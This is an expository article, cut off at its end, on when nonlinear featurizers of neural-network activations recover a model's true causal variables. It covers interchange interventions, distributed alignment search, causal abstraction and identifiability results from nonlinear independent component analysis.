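# When do nonlinear featurizations of activations recover the model's real variables?

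## Reading variables out of a network's activations

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out. Anyone who has a network's weights can read its activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input, but there are thousands of them and none are labeled. Researchers therefore propose a quantity that the network might compute on the way to its answer, such as the carry digit in a sum, and look for it in the activations.

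A network's internal state at one layer is a vector h of *activations*, with one number per unit (or neuron). A language model has such a vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Work on a single layer treats the network as two parts, one that turns the input into h and one that turns h into the output.

A neuron can help represent several concepts, and a concept can be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually re-describe h in new coordinates before they look for variables. A *featurizer* φ maps h to a new vector z = φ(h), whose coordinates, singly or in blocks, are the candidate variables, or features. Interventions need an invertible φ, because φ⁻¹ has to turn the altered z back into an activation vector that the network can process. Papers on causal abstraction call such a φ an alignment map. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov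 and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which entrants submit a featurizer and the place in the network where it applies. The organisers then change a concept in the new coordinates and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should.

Most featurizers in use are linear. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) lists principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and learned rotations as common sources of linear featurizers, and notes that each computes a feature's value by projecting the activation vector onto a line. A nonlinear featurizer is typically a small neural network designed so that its input can be recovered exactly from its output.

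A *probe* is a simpler tool: a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from h, such as whether a word is a noun. It has no inverse and doesn't change the network's computation.

### What a hypothesized variable is

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four objects, and the output is True if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) give True, while (A, B, C, C) gives False.

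The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate truth values, "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches", and then checks whether they agree. Another algorithm computes only the left value and does everything else in a single final step. A third copies the first object forward and does all the computation at the end. All three return the same answer on every input, so we can't tell which one a network resembles by testing only its inputs and outputs. Distinguishing them requires changing an intermediate value. A *causal variable* is an intermediate quantity whose change alters the output in a way the algorithm specifies.

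*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a change. The *base* input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and the *source* input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. The algorithm outputs False for each. If it runs on the base but "the right pair matches" is given its value from the source, then the left and right values are both True, and the output is True. A network that answers True after the corresponding change cannot be copying its answer from either input.

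### The interchange intervention, step by step

The corresponding change in a network is an *interchange intervention*. It goes like this:

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the activation vectors at the chosen layer.
2. Map both vectors through φ.
3. In the base's new coordinates, overwrite the coordinate (or block) under test with the source's value. Leave the rest alone.
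4. Map the result back through φ⁻¹.
5. Put this vector in place of the base's original activations and let the remaining layers run.
6. Make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy case that shows why the choice of φ matters. The task is logical "and" on two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1. The network has two hidden units. The first computes 0.94p − 0.34q and the second computes 0.34p + 0.94q. The network outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. The hypothesized algorithm has one variable that holds p and another that holds q. The test of the variable for p uses the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). The algorithm takes p = 1 from the source and keeps q = 1 from the base, so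 it predicts "true".

| Coordinates | Base | Source | After swapping the first coordinate | Sum of the units minus 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0.60, 1.28) | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26, "false" |
| Rotated by −20° | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.08, "true" |

The hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Swapping a raw unit changes a mixture of p and q, so the network's output doesn't match the algorithm's. Rotating the vector back first makes its first coordinate exactly p.

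*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. When IIA is 1, every swap tested has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. If base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy (Geiger et al., 2025).

A high IIA means little unless one knows what a useless feature would score on the same pairs. The toy network is small enough to compute IIA by hand. The rotated coordinate agrees with the algorithm on all sixteen ordered pairs of base and source. The raw first unit fails only on the pair in the table, so it scores 15/16, or about 0.94. An intervention that changes nothing would still score 12/16, because "and" is usually false with or without an intervention.

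### Training the map

A person can see the right rotation in the toy network, but finding it in a real network requires a search. Earlier methods searched through groups of neurons by brute force. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the rotation by gradient descent. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls methods like DAS "what-then-where" because they first choose an algorithm and then look for a place in the network that fits it.

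The researcher fixes the layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. A leftover block takes whatever the algorithm has no use for, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as the functionally irrelevant part of the activity. Then training begins. Draw a base and a source, work out from the algorithm what the output should be after the swap, perform the swap in the network with the current φ, and compute the loss:

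loss = −log (probability the network gives, after the swap, to the output the algorithm predicts)

Gradient descent adjusts φ to lower the average loss over many such draws, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. In the original method φ is a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix), though the 2023 paper mentions in passing that any invertible and differentiable map would work in principle. After training, researchers measure IIA on held-out pairs.

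DAS takes its training signal entirely from the researcher's hypothesis. It searches for a map under which the network behaves as if it had the proposed variable, rather than for whatever variables the activations contain. The loss depends only on final outputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, observe that the method involves largely no check on how the intermediate values correspond, and that a low loss is then taken as sufficient evidence that the algorithm describes the network.

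### Causal abstraction does not require linearity

The theory behind these tests is *causal abstraction*, the relation in which a detailed system and a simpler one respond alike to matching interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gave the definitions that later work builds on. The definitions use a map τ that translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. If the simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one, then intervening on the detailed model, running it and translating the result with τ gives the same state as translating the intervention first and then running the simple model. This holds for every intervention that the definition allows. A stricter version, *constructive abstraction*, also requires each high-level variable to depend on its own separate group of low-level variables, though some low-level variables may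 belong to no group.

This stricter version is awkward for neural networks because its low-level variables are individual neurons. The usual fix is to apply φ first and require a constructive abstraction of the new coordinates, which is what DAS searches for.

None of this mentions straight lines. τ can be any function that reaches every high-level state, and φ can be any invertible map. One of Beckers and Halpern's own examples is nonlinear: the detailed model has an object's velocity, height and mass, the simple model has its kinetic and potential energy, and τ uses the textbook formulas, ½ × mass × velocity² and 9.81 × mass × height. The energies form an abstraction as long as interventions set all three low-level quantities together. (Setting the mass alone breaks it, because that has no single counterpart among the energies.)

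So linearity is a separate assumption, known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. Its best-known wording, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces to Elhage and colleagues in 2022, is that networks "represent input features as directions in activation space". Sutter and colleagues (2025) state it slightly more broadly, saying that networks encode information in linear subspaces. The word "feature" has no settled meaning, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same. Here we need only what these versions share. If the hypothesis holds for a variable, a rotation can bring that variable onto its own coordinate or block of coordinates, so φ need not be more complex than a rotation.

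Whether the linear representation hypothesis holds is an empirical question. Networks compute nonlinear functions, so there is no obvious reason why everything they represent should lie along straight directions, and researchers have reported representations that do not. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose not to build the hypothesis into their theory. They wanted a framework that allows any decomposition into separable parts, so that researchers can test by experiment which decompositions are good.

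### Missing a variable and manufacturing one

That openness has a price. There are two ways for a featurizer to mislead.

Searching only over rotations can miss a variable that is there. A network might record a truth value by placing its activations on one of two concentric circles, the inner one for true and the outer one for false. Projecting the activations onto any line mixes the two circles. A researcher who tries only rotations therefore gets a poor IIA and concludes that the network does not compute the variable, even though a change to polar coordinates would have put it on its own axis.

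A featurizer can also create the variable itself. In hierarchical equality, for example, an early layer might only carry the four objects forward, without comparing them. A flexible φ can compare the left pair and store whether it matches in its first coordinate. If we change that coordinate from True to False, the inverse map can produce the activation vector for a different set of four objects, in which the left pair does not match. The rest of the network then computes the correct output for those objects in its usual way, which is the output the algorithm predicts. IIA is perfect even though the intermediate step existed only inside the featurizer.

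Enlarging the family of allowed maps makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. The best achievable IIA cannot fall as the family grows, since the larger family contains every map in the smaller one. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm. They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma, meaning that without the linearity requirement there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in a map for a given gain in accuracy.

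Restricting featurizations to linear maps doesn't fully prevent spurious features either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that even rotations can produce them by combining a direction that only separates inputs with an unrelated direction that steers outputs.

### Three senses of "recovering a real variable"

Claims to have found a variable often run together three things that need different evidence.

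The weakest claim is that someone can *decode* the variable from the activations, which requires only a probe with good accuracy. This is close to trivial with a powerful enough probe. If no two inputs produce the same h, then h determines the input, and a sufficiently complex function of h can return any property of the input. Restricting the probe to be linear makes success more informative, but success still does not show that the network uses the property or guarantee a way to change it. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear classifier may separate the values of a concept even when no consistent direction leads from one value to another.

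The claim that the network *uses* the variable is more demanding. Sutter and colleagues (2026) define a feature as having an input side (which value it takes on which input) and an output side (what its value does to the answer). A probe examines the input side. To examine the output side, researchers push activations along some direction and watch the output change. The network uses the variable only if a single internal quantity has both sides during normal operation. Interchange interventions improve on probes by testing the two sides jointly, but a featurizer can also combine an input side and an output side that the network keeps separate. Agreement under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature.

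The strongest claim is that the evidence *singles the variable out* from its rivals. This can only be required up to harmless relabelling, such as recording True as −5 instead of 1. But some relabellings do harm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to hierarchical equality. Let L and R be the truth values of "left matches" and "right matches". Suppose we keep R but replace L with a new coordinate that is true when L and R differ. The new pair still determines L, so a flexible probe would decode L as well as before. But setting L to false now means copying the current value of R into the first coordinate. That intervention no longer sets one variable to a fixed value, and L no longer has its own coordinate, since computing it takes both.

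Zaghw and colleagues also identify which changes of representation are safe for variables that occupy blocks of coordinates. Any invertible change within a block is safe, even a nonlinear one, and so is shuffling the coordinates, provided that the record of which coordinates belong to which concept is updated to match. These changes preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks. Any other change breaks at least one, though a particular abstraction may survive.

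Hidden variables are *identifiable* if the available evidence determines them up to a stated set of harmless changes. Even a featurizer with perfect IIA is not identifiable if a second featurizer fits the same evidence equally well and no harmless change can turn it into the first.

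## Independent factors that are not the true ones

One could choose among rival featurizers by requiring the coordinates to be statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. This approach, called *independent component analysis* (ICA), has worked well in signal processing. When several people talk at once in a room with several microphones, each microphone records a mixture of the voices, and ICA can often separate them because the speakers talk independently.

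The problem starts with hidden sources s = (s1, …, sn) that are independent, so their joint density is the product p1(s1) × … × pn(sn). Nobody observes the sources. What one observes is

x = f(s)

where the mixing function f is smooth and invertible but unknown. The task is to find a map g that takes x back to the sources. In *nonlinear ICA*, f may be any such function. For a network, x is the activation vector h, f is the way the network writes its variables into the activations, and g is the featurizer φ.

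Some ambiguity is unavoidable because independent sources stay independent when they are reordered or when each is transformed separately. For example, if s1 and s2 are independent, so are s1³ and s2. Success therefore means recovering the sources up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one.

### Linear mixtures have an answer

If f is a matrix, so that x = As, independence is enough to recover the sources up to order and scale, provided at most one is Gaussian. Pierre Comon's 1994 theorem is the standard reference. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a short proof for smooth densities, which takes only a few lines when there are two sources.

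First transform the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. After that, only a rotation (or a reflection) of the sources remains unknown. Suppose that rotating the sources by an angle θ gives new coordinates u1 and u2 that are also independent. The log density is then a function of u1 plus a function of u2, so its mixed second derivative is zero. In terms of the sources, that derivative equals

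sin θ cos θ × [(log p2)″(s2) − (log p1)″(s1)]

If θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the factor in front is zero, and the rotation only reorders the sources or flips their signs. For any other θ, the bracket must be zero for every s1 and s2, so both second derivatives must equal the same constant. Both log densities are then quadratic, so the sources are Gaussian with equal variance. Together they form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so no method could find the original axes.

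### The Darmois construction

With a nonlinear f this guarantee disappears. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if nothing limits the mixing functions, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ by more than order and relabelling. One way to build a false solution goes back to the statistician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. For two observed variables it is

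z1 = P(X1 ≤ x1)

z2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1)

Here z1 is the percentile of x1 in the data, and z2 is the percentile of x2 among the data points with the same x1. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, so z2 has the same distribution for every value of x1. It is therefore independent of x1, and so of z1. With more variables, each new coordinate is the percentile of the next x among the points with the same values of all the earlier x's.

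The construction makes no use of the true sources. As Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), it produces independent coordinates even from data whose sources were dependent, so finding such coordinates isn't evidence that the sources were independent.

For example, let s1 and s2 be independent and uniform on [0, 1], and suppose we observe their sum x1 = s1 + s2 and difference x2 = s1 − s2. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because if the sum is 0.1, the difference must lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

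Take a sum t of at most 1. The probability that the sum is no more than t is the area of a triangle, t²/2. Among points whose sum is exactly t, s1 is uniform between 0 and t. The difference is 2s1 − t, which rises with s1, so its percentile is s1/t. This gives

z1 = (s1 + s2)²/2

z2 = s1/(s1 + s2)

(For sums above 1, the formulas are 1 − (2 − s1 − s2)²/2 and (1 − s2)/(2 − s1 − s2).)

| s1 | s2 | z1 | z2 |
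|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Raising s1 alone from 0.1 to 0.4 changes both z1 and z2, and raising z1 alone from 0.125 to 0.5 doubles both s1 and s2. But z1 and z2 are uniform and independent, just as s1 and s2 are, so no statistic computed from the coordinates alone can show which pair is real.

The mixture in this example is linear and its sources are not Gaussian, so linear ICA would have recovered s1 and s2. (Comon's theorem covers uniform sources, although the short proof above needs smoother densities.) Recovery fails here because the unmixing map can be any function, not just a linear one.

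Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti note that one can also take a function of x1 and x2 other than their sum as the first coordinate, then construct a second coordinate independent of it. Almost any quantity can therefore appear to be an independent component. Requiring non-Gaussian sources doesn't rule out these solutions, because a nonlinear map can stretch each coordinate to have any desired distribution.

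### Maps that leave the distribution unchanged

Another family of false solutions comes from transforming the correct one. Suppose g has recovered the sources. We can then apply a *measure-preserving* map, which moves points around without changing how many lie in any region. The result has the same distribution as before, so its coordinates are still independent, but each may now depend on several sources.

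One method constructs false independent factors from any independent sources with smooth densities. It converts each source to its percentile and then to the matching value of a standard Gaussian. It then rotates the resulting vector, which leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, and reverses the conversions. With uniform sources and a rotation of 45 degrees, (0.1, 0.4) becomes roughly (0.23, 0.14). Raising s1 to 0.4 changes the result to (0.50, 0.36), so one source again affects both coordinates.

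A second method rotates points about a centre by an angle that depends on their distance from it. Every thin ring turns as a unit, so uniformly spread points stay uniformly spread. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to construct a counterexample to a theorem in the first version of Wang and Jordan's *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021). The theorem required only that every combination of the coordinates' possible values can occur, which is a weaker condition than independence. Ghosh and colleagues took points spread uniformly over a square with sides of length 2. They rotated the points within 0.9 of the centre, by up to about 186 degrees at the centre, and left the rest in place. The coordinates before and after the rotation both satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but they are not relabellings of each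 other. Wang and Jordan later added an assumption to exclude such cases, though Ghosh and colleagues think it is unclear what the new assumption requires of the process that generates the data.

Knowing part of f may not help either, because the twist can be confined to the interior. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) note in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that even if f is known everywhere near the edge of the region where the sources lie, uncountably many smooth deformations fit the data equally well. Replacing independence with another fixed assumption about the sources' joint distribution doesn't solve the problem, since measure-preserving maps exist for dependent variables too.

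### Disentanglement without labels

In the late 2010s many machine learning researchers hoped to learn, without labels, *disentangled* representations of images, which have one coordinate for each factor such as shape, position or colour. Their main tool was the variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a few numbers and another reconstructs the image from them. Variants added penalties that push those numbers towards independence.

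*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can, in general, recover the true sources from images alone. The proof uses the rotated-Gaussian recipe with a matrix that has no zero entries, so that almost everywhere each new coordinate depends on every source. The new coordinates and the original sources generate exactly the same images, so the images can't show which set is the true one.

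The theorem does not rule out that real autoencoders favour the right solution anyway, for instance because of their architecture. To test this, Locatello and colleagues ran six methods, each at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds, on seven image data sets whose true factors were known. They scored the resulting 12,600 models with six measures of disentanglement.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with poor settings and a good seed often beat one with good settings and a bad seed.

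The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the good runs. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to disentanglement. The researchers also took the settings that did best on one seed and compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. The chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time on a new seed with the same data set and measure, 59.3% on a different data set, and 54.9% when both the data set and the measure changed. Guessing would give at least 50%.

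The study covers one generation of image autoencoders, with settings fixed in advance. Some models scored well, but identifying them required the true labels. A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports systematic differences among the measures used to score models, so there is some doubt about what counts as success even when the labels are available.

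### Restricting the mixing function

There are two main ways to rule out independent factors that are not the true ones. One is to add auxiliary variables, such as a time index or class label, as *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) does. The other is to keep the original data and assume more about f.

| Assumption about f | Meaning | What independence then determines |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x = As | The sources up to order and scale, if at most one is Gaussian |
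| Conformal | f preserves angles | The sources up to order, sign, shifts and one common scale, under mild conditions on their densities |
| Orthogonal | At every point, different sources move x in perpendicular directions | f up to isolated alternatives, if its values near the boundary are known; full recovery is a conjecture |
| Sparse structure | For each source, some set of observed variables has only that source in common | The sources up to order and separate relabelling, given further conditions |
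| Volume-preserving | f neither expands nor compresses volume | Not the sources |

Conformal maps give the strongest nonlinear guarantee, but they are a small family. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that with two sources, such a map is determined up to a rotation. Buchholz and colleagues removed that ambiguity and extended the result to any number of sources, again with at most one Gaussian. In three or more dimensions, however, a theorem of Liouville limits conformal maps from a space to itself to rotations, reflections, shifts and scalings, possibly combined with one inversion (which turns space inside out around a point). These maps are barely more general than linear ones. The family is much richer when a few sources trace out a curved surface in a larger space, which is closer to what one would expect of a network with thousands of neurons and a few variables of interest.

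Orthogonal maps allow more curvature. Gresele and colleagues proposed them under the name *independent mechanism analysis*. Their idea is that the sources should affect the data in ways that are not tuned to each other, just as speakers at a party don't choose their positions to suit one another's microphones. They measure departures from this with

C = average over s of [Σ log ‖∂f/∂si‖ − log |det J|]

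where ∂f/∂si is the direction and speed at which x moves as si increases, and J is the matrix with these vectors as its columns. C is zero if the vectors are perpendicular almost everywhere, and positive otherwise.

In the sum-and-difference example, raising s1 moves x along (1, 1) and raising s2 moves it along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so C = 0. With the Darmois coordinates, at the point (0.1, 0.4), raising z1 moves x along (1, −0.6) and raising z2 moves it along (0, 1). Those lines cross at about 59 degrees, so the bracket in the formula is about 0.15 instead of 0. The criterion therefore favours the true sources, even though both pairs are equally independent.

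Gresele and colleagues proved that every Darmois solution has a positive C when the observed variables depend on each other. They also trained networks to unmix five or seven sources, with and without a penalty on C. Most networks fitted the data well either way, but those trained with the penalty recovered the sources more accurately, so a good fit alone was little evidence that the sources were right.

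Ghosh and colleagues point out that this result rules out the known false solutions but doesn't prove that there are no others. Buchholz and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that no smooth deformation of an orthogonal map in the interior keeps it orthogonal and leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. They also found exceptions, such as a cloud of observed points with perfect rotational symmetry in three dimensions. Suitably rescaled distance from the center, latitude and longitude are valid independent coordinates for this cloud, wherever one puts the north pole.

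Preserving volume, by contrast, is too weak a condition. Buchholz and colleagues prove that it leaves the sources undetermined even if their distribution is known, and they compare it to the flow of an incompressible fluid, which can be stirred in endless ways. A featurizer built as an invertible network that repeatedly adds a function of half its coordinates to the other half preserves volume automatically, but this does not help identify the variables.

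Sparse structure relies on which sources affect which observed variables. Suppose x1 depends on s1 and s2, x2 on s2 and s3, and x3 on s3 and s1. Then x1 and x3 share only s1, x1 and x2 share only s2, and x2 and x3 share only s3. In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) prove that if every source can be singled out in this way, and a technical condition on how the dependencies vary also holds, a map with no more dependencies than the true one recovers the sources. Intuitively, a false solution mixes the sources and so needs extra dependencies. The sum and difference fail the condition because both depend on both sources. The theorem also requires as many observed variables as sources. With more observed variables, Zheng and colleagues' nonlinear result excludes only rotations.

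### What carries over to activations

If a researcher trains a flexible featurizer on activation vectors and requires only that it be invertible and have independent coordinates, the impossibility results apply directly, at least for continuous variables. The independence of the resulting coordinates is not evidence that the network computes them. A candidate feature's independence from the rest of φ(h) is not evidence either, because a flexible map can produce it for almost any candidate.

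Many causal variables are discrete, and for these, whether a test of independence can rule out a false variable depends on the data. In the earlier hierarchical equality example, the truth value L can be replaced by a coordinate that is true when L and R differ. When L and R are independent and L is true half the time, the new coordinate is also independent of R, so the test cannot distinguish it from L. If L is instead true 30% of the time, the new coordinate is true in 30% of the cases where R is false and 70% of those where R is true, so the test would reject it.

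Variables in a real algorithm may also depend on each other. The carry in an addition depends on the digits, and concepts in ordinary text tend to occur together. A search for independent coordinates then favors coordinates other than the true variables, even if it covers only linear maps.

The positive results are harder to transfer because they rest on assumptions about how the network encodes its variables. Restricting φ to conformal maps doesn't make the encoding conformal. If the encoding lies outside the assumed class, the search may still return coordinates, but the guarantee no longer holds. The same applies to restricting φ to rotations, which relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Sparse structure is also a problem because it depends on individual neurons, and networks often spread a concept over many of them.

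The prospects for recovering a network's real variables are better than the theorems suggest, for two reasons. The Darmois argument assumes that data points are independent draws from one distribution, but the order of tokens in a text carries further information. More importantly, researchers can intervene on a network, whereas ICA relies only on passive observation.

Suppose the later layers in the sum-and-difference example output True when s1 exceeds 0.3, and a researcher mistakes z1 for s1. The base input is (0.1, 0.4) and the source input is (0.4, 0.4). Swapping in the source's s1 gives (0.4, 0.4), and the output is True. Swapping in the source's z1 instead gives z = (0.32, 0.2), which corresponds to s1 = 0.16 and s2 = 0.64, and the output is False. One intervention thus reveals an error that no amount of passive data could. The test works because the researcher fixed z1 before looking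 at the outputs. DAS lacks this safeguard because it trains φ on the outputs.

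## Extra context that makes recovery possible

Two independent Gaussian sources, each with variance 1, form a round cloud, which can't show which axes are the original ones. Now suppose there is also data from a second context, in which s1 has variance 4 and s2 still has variance 1, and the same function f turns sources into observations in both contexts. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

y1 = (s1 + s2)/√2

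y2 = (s2 − s1)/√2

In the second context both of these have variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. They are dependent, so we can reject the rotation. For a rotation by an angle θ the covariance is −1.5 × sin 2θ. This is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation at most swaps the variables and flips signs.

The second context alone would not have been enough, because one could halve s1 to make the cloud round again and then rotate it. Requiring a single map to give independent coordinates in both contexts rules out the false solutions. The label that distinguishes the contexts is an *auxiliary variable*, u. It can be a time index, a class label or anything else observed along with x that changes the distribution of the sources.

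Some changes of context don't help. If both variances rise from 1 to 4, the cloud stays round and every rotation still fits the data. Or suppose there is a third source, s3, that, like s2, has variance 1 in both contexts. Then s2 and s3 form a round cloud at every value of s1, and we can rotate them by an angle that depends on s1. This leaves the distribution unchanged in both contexts, but the new coordinates mix all three sources.

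### How much the context has to change

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved that enough variation between contexts determines the sources up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each one. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

1. The observations are x = f(s), where f is smooth and invertible, is the same in every context, and has as many outputs as there are sources.
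2. The sources are independent given u, so that log p(s|u) = q1(s1, u) + … + qn(sn, u), with each qi smooth in si.
3. The context affects the sources in sufficiently varied ways.

The sources may be dependent overall. If one context raises the means of both s1 and s2, the two sources are correlated in the pooled data but can still be independent within each context.

The third assumption, the *variability condition*, is the demanding one. For a point s and a context u, let w(s, u) be the vector of 2n numbers containing the first and second derivatives of each source's log density qi with respect to si. The condition is that at every point s there are 2n + 1 contexts, u0 to u2n, for which the 2n differences w(s, uj) − w(s, u0) are linearly independent.

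The number 2n + 1 comes from the proof. Suppose that a featurizer produces other coordinates y that are also independent given every u. Their log density is then a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so its mixed derivative with respect to any two coordinates yj and yk is zero. Written in terms of the true sources, this says

Σ [qi″ × (∂si/∂yj)(∂si/∂yk) + qi′ × ∂²si/∂yj∂yk] + (a term that does not depend on u) = 0

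Subtracting the equation for u0 from the equations for the other contexts removes the last term. That leaves 2n linear equations in 2n unknowns: n products of first derivatives and n mixed second derivatives. The variability condition makes zero the only solution. No source therefore depends on both yj and yk, so each source depends on a single coordinate.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that many identifiability proofs rely on the quantity log p(s|u) − log p(s|u0). Everything the contexts u and u0 share cancels in this difference, leaving only the effect of the context.

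### Changes that are too simple

The Gaussian example fails the variability condition, however many contexts we add. A Gaussian source with mean 0 and variance σ² has a log density with slope −s/σ² and curvature −1/σ². The slope is s times the curvature, so a change in variance changes both in a fixed proportion. Each source therefore contributes only one independent direction to the differences, which gives n sources at most n of the 2n directions the condition requires.

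The same happens whenever the context acts through a single number λ that multiplies a fixed function T:

p(si|u) ∝ Q(si) × exp[T(si) λ(u)]

This is an *exponential family* of order one. The changes in slope and curvature are always in the ratio of T′ to T″, so the condition can't hold. A family of order two has two such functions with separate multipliers, so it can meet the condition. For example, if a Gaussian's mean μ and variance σ² both change, the slope is (μ − s)/σ², and shifting μ changes the slope but not the curvature. Hyvärinen and colleagues say in passing that this family is also too simple, but that conflicts with their criterion, which only requires that the two directions not be proportional.

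Some recovery is still possible when the condition fails. For order-one families, the same paper proves that enough contexts determine the values T(si) up to a linear map. When only the variances of Gaussians change, we can therefore recover linear mixtures of s1² and s2².

### Training a network to spot shuffled contexts

The theorem comes with a training method, *generalized contrastive learning*. Pair each observation x with its own u, then make a second data set by shuffling the u's, and train a classifier to tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones. The classifier's score must have the form

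r(x, u) = ψ1(g1(x), u) + … + ψn(gn(x), u)

where the g's and ψ's are neural networks. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score is log p(x|u) − log p(x). Rewriting both densities in terms of the sources multiplies each by the same volume factor, which cancels, so the score also equals log p(s|u) − log p(s). Each ψ receives only one feature. Under the theorem's assumptions, which here include an invertible g, the classifier can reach the best score only if each feature depends on a single source.

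Two earlier methods by Hyvärinen and Morioka fit the same scheme. In *time-contrastive learning*, a network predicts which segment of a time series a data point came from. In *permutation-contrastive learning*, u is the previous observation, and the network distinguishes real successive pairs from random ones. In a simulation with five sources and 65,536 data points, Hyvärinen and colleagues found that the general method recovered the sources about as well as time-contrastive learning.

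### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, reach a related result by modelling the data directly. Their *identifiable variational autoencoder* is an ordinary variational autoencoder except that the distribution of its hidden variables depends on u. It allows noise, and it allows more observed variables than hidden ones, which suits a network with thousands of neurons and a few variables of interest.

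In exchange, the sources must come from exponential families of some order k, and the model needs nk + 1 contexts for which the nk differences in the multipliers λ are linearly independent. The basic guarantee is weaker than that of the 2019 theorem because it recovers the functions T of the sources only up to a linear map.

Further conditions can remove the linear ambiguity. For k of 2 or more, some extra smoothness is enough. For k = 1, some extra smoothness is enough if T also both rises and falls, as s² does. The Gaussian example has n = 2 and k = 1, so it needs three contexts. Adding a third context with variances 1 and 4 satisfies the condition, and the sources are then determined up to their order and a separate transformation of each, at least among models of this family.

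If only the means of the Gaussians change between contexts, however, no number of contexts is enough to recover the variables. With equal variances, each context is a round cloud with a different centre, and rotating all the clouds together leaves each of them round.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five sources and 40 contexts of 1,000 points each. The average correlation between recovered and true sources was above 0.95, while three autoencoders that did not use u recovered the sources poorly.

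Willetts and Paige (2021), in *I Don't Need u*, tested whether a model needs u to learn the same representation each time it is retrained. They compared the identifiable autoencoder with one that learns its own clusters and uses them in place of u. On several data sets, the clustering model was just as repeatable. This is not evidence that it found the true sources, since a model's built-in biases can lead it to the same wrong answer every time. Agreement between training runs is therefore poor evidence of recovery, with or without u.

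They also stress that the result depends on the choice of u. Sorting the same objects by shape or by colour can lead to different representations. If two choices of u give different coordinates even with ample data, they can't both satisfy the theorem's assumptions for the same sources.

### Limited data

All of these guarantees assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derived the first error bound for the contrastive method with a finite sample. They bound the average squared size of the mixed second derivatives from the proof above. (By itself this measure would miss a linear mixture such as s1 = y1 + y2, but the products of first derivatives come out of the same linear system, so the argument appears to control them too.)

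The part of the bound that depends on the sample size N shrinks like N to the power −1/4, so halving that part takes sixteen times as much data. The bound also grows as the variability condition comes closer to failing, so contexts that differ only slightly may satisfy the theorem's condition and still be useless in practice. Making the network more flexible can also hurt recovery. With 5,000 or 10,000 samples, recovery improved as the network's layers widened from 4 to 64 units, then got worse as they widened further.

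Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gives a much more optimistic formula. To recover n sources with error ε, except with probability δ, the required sample size is proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)

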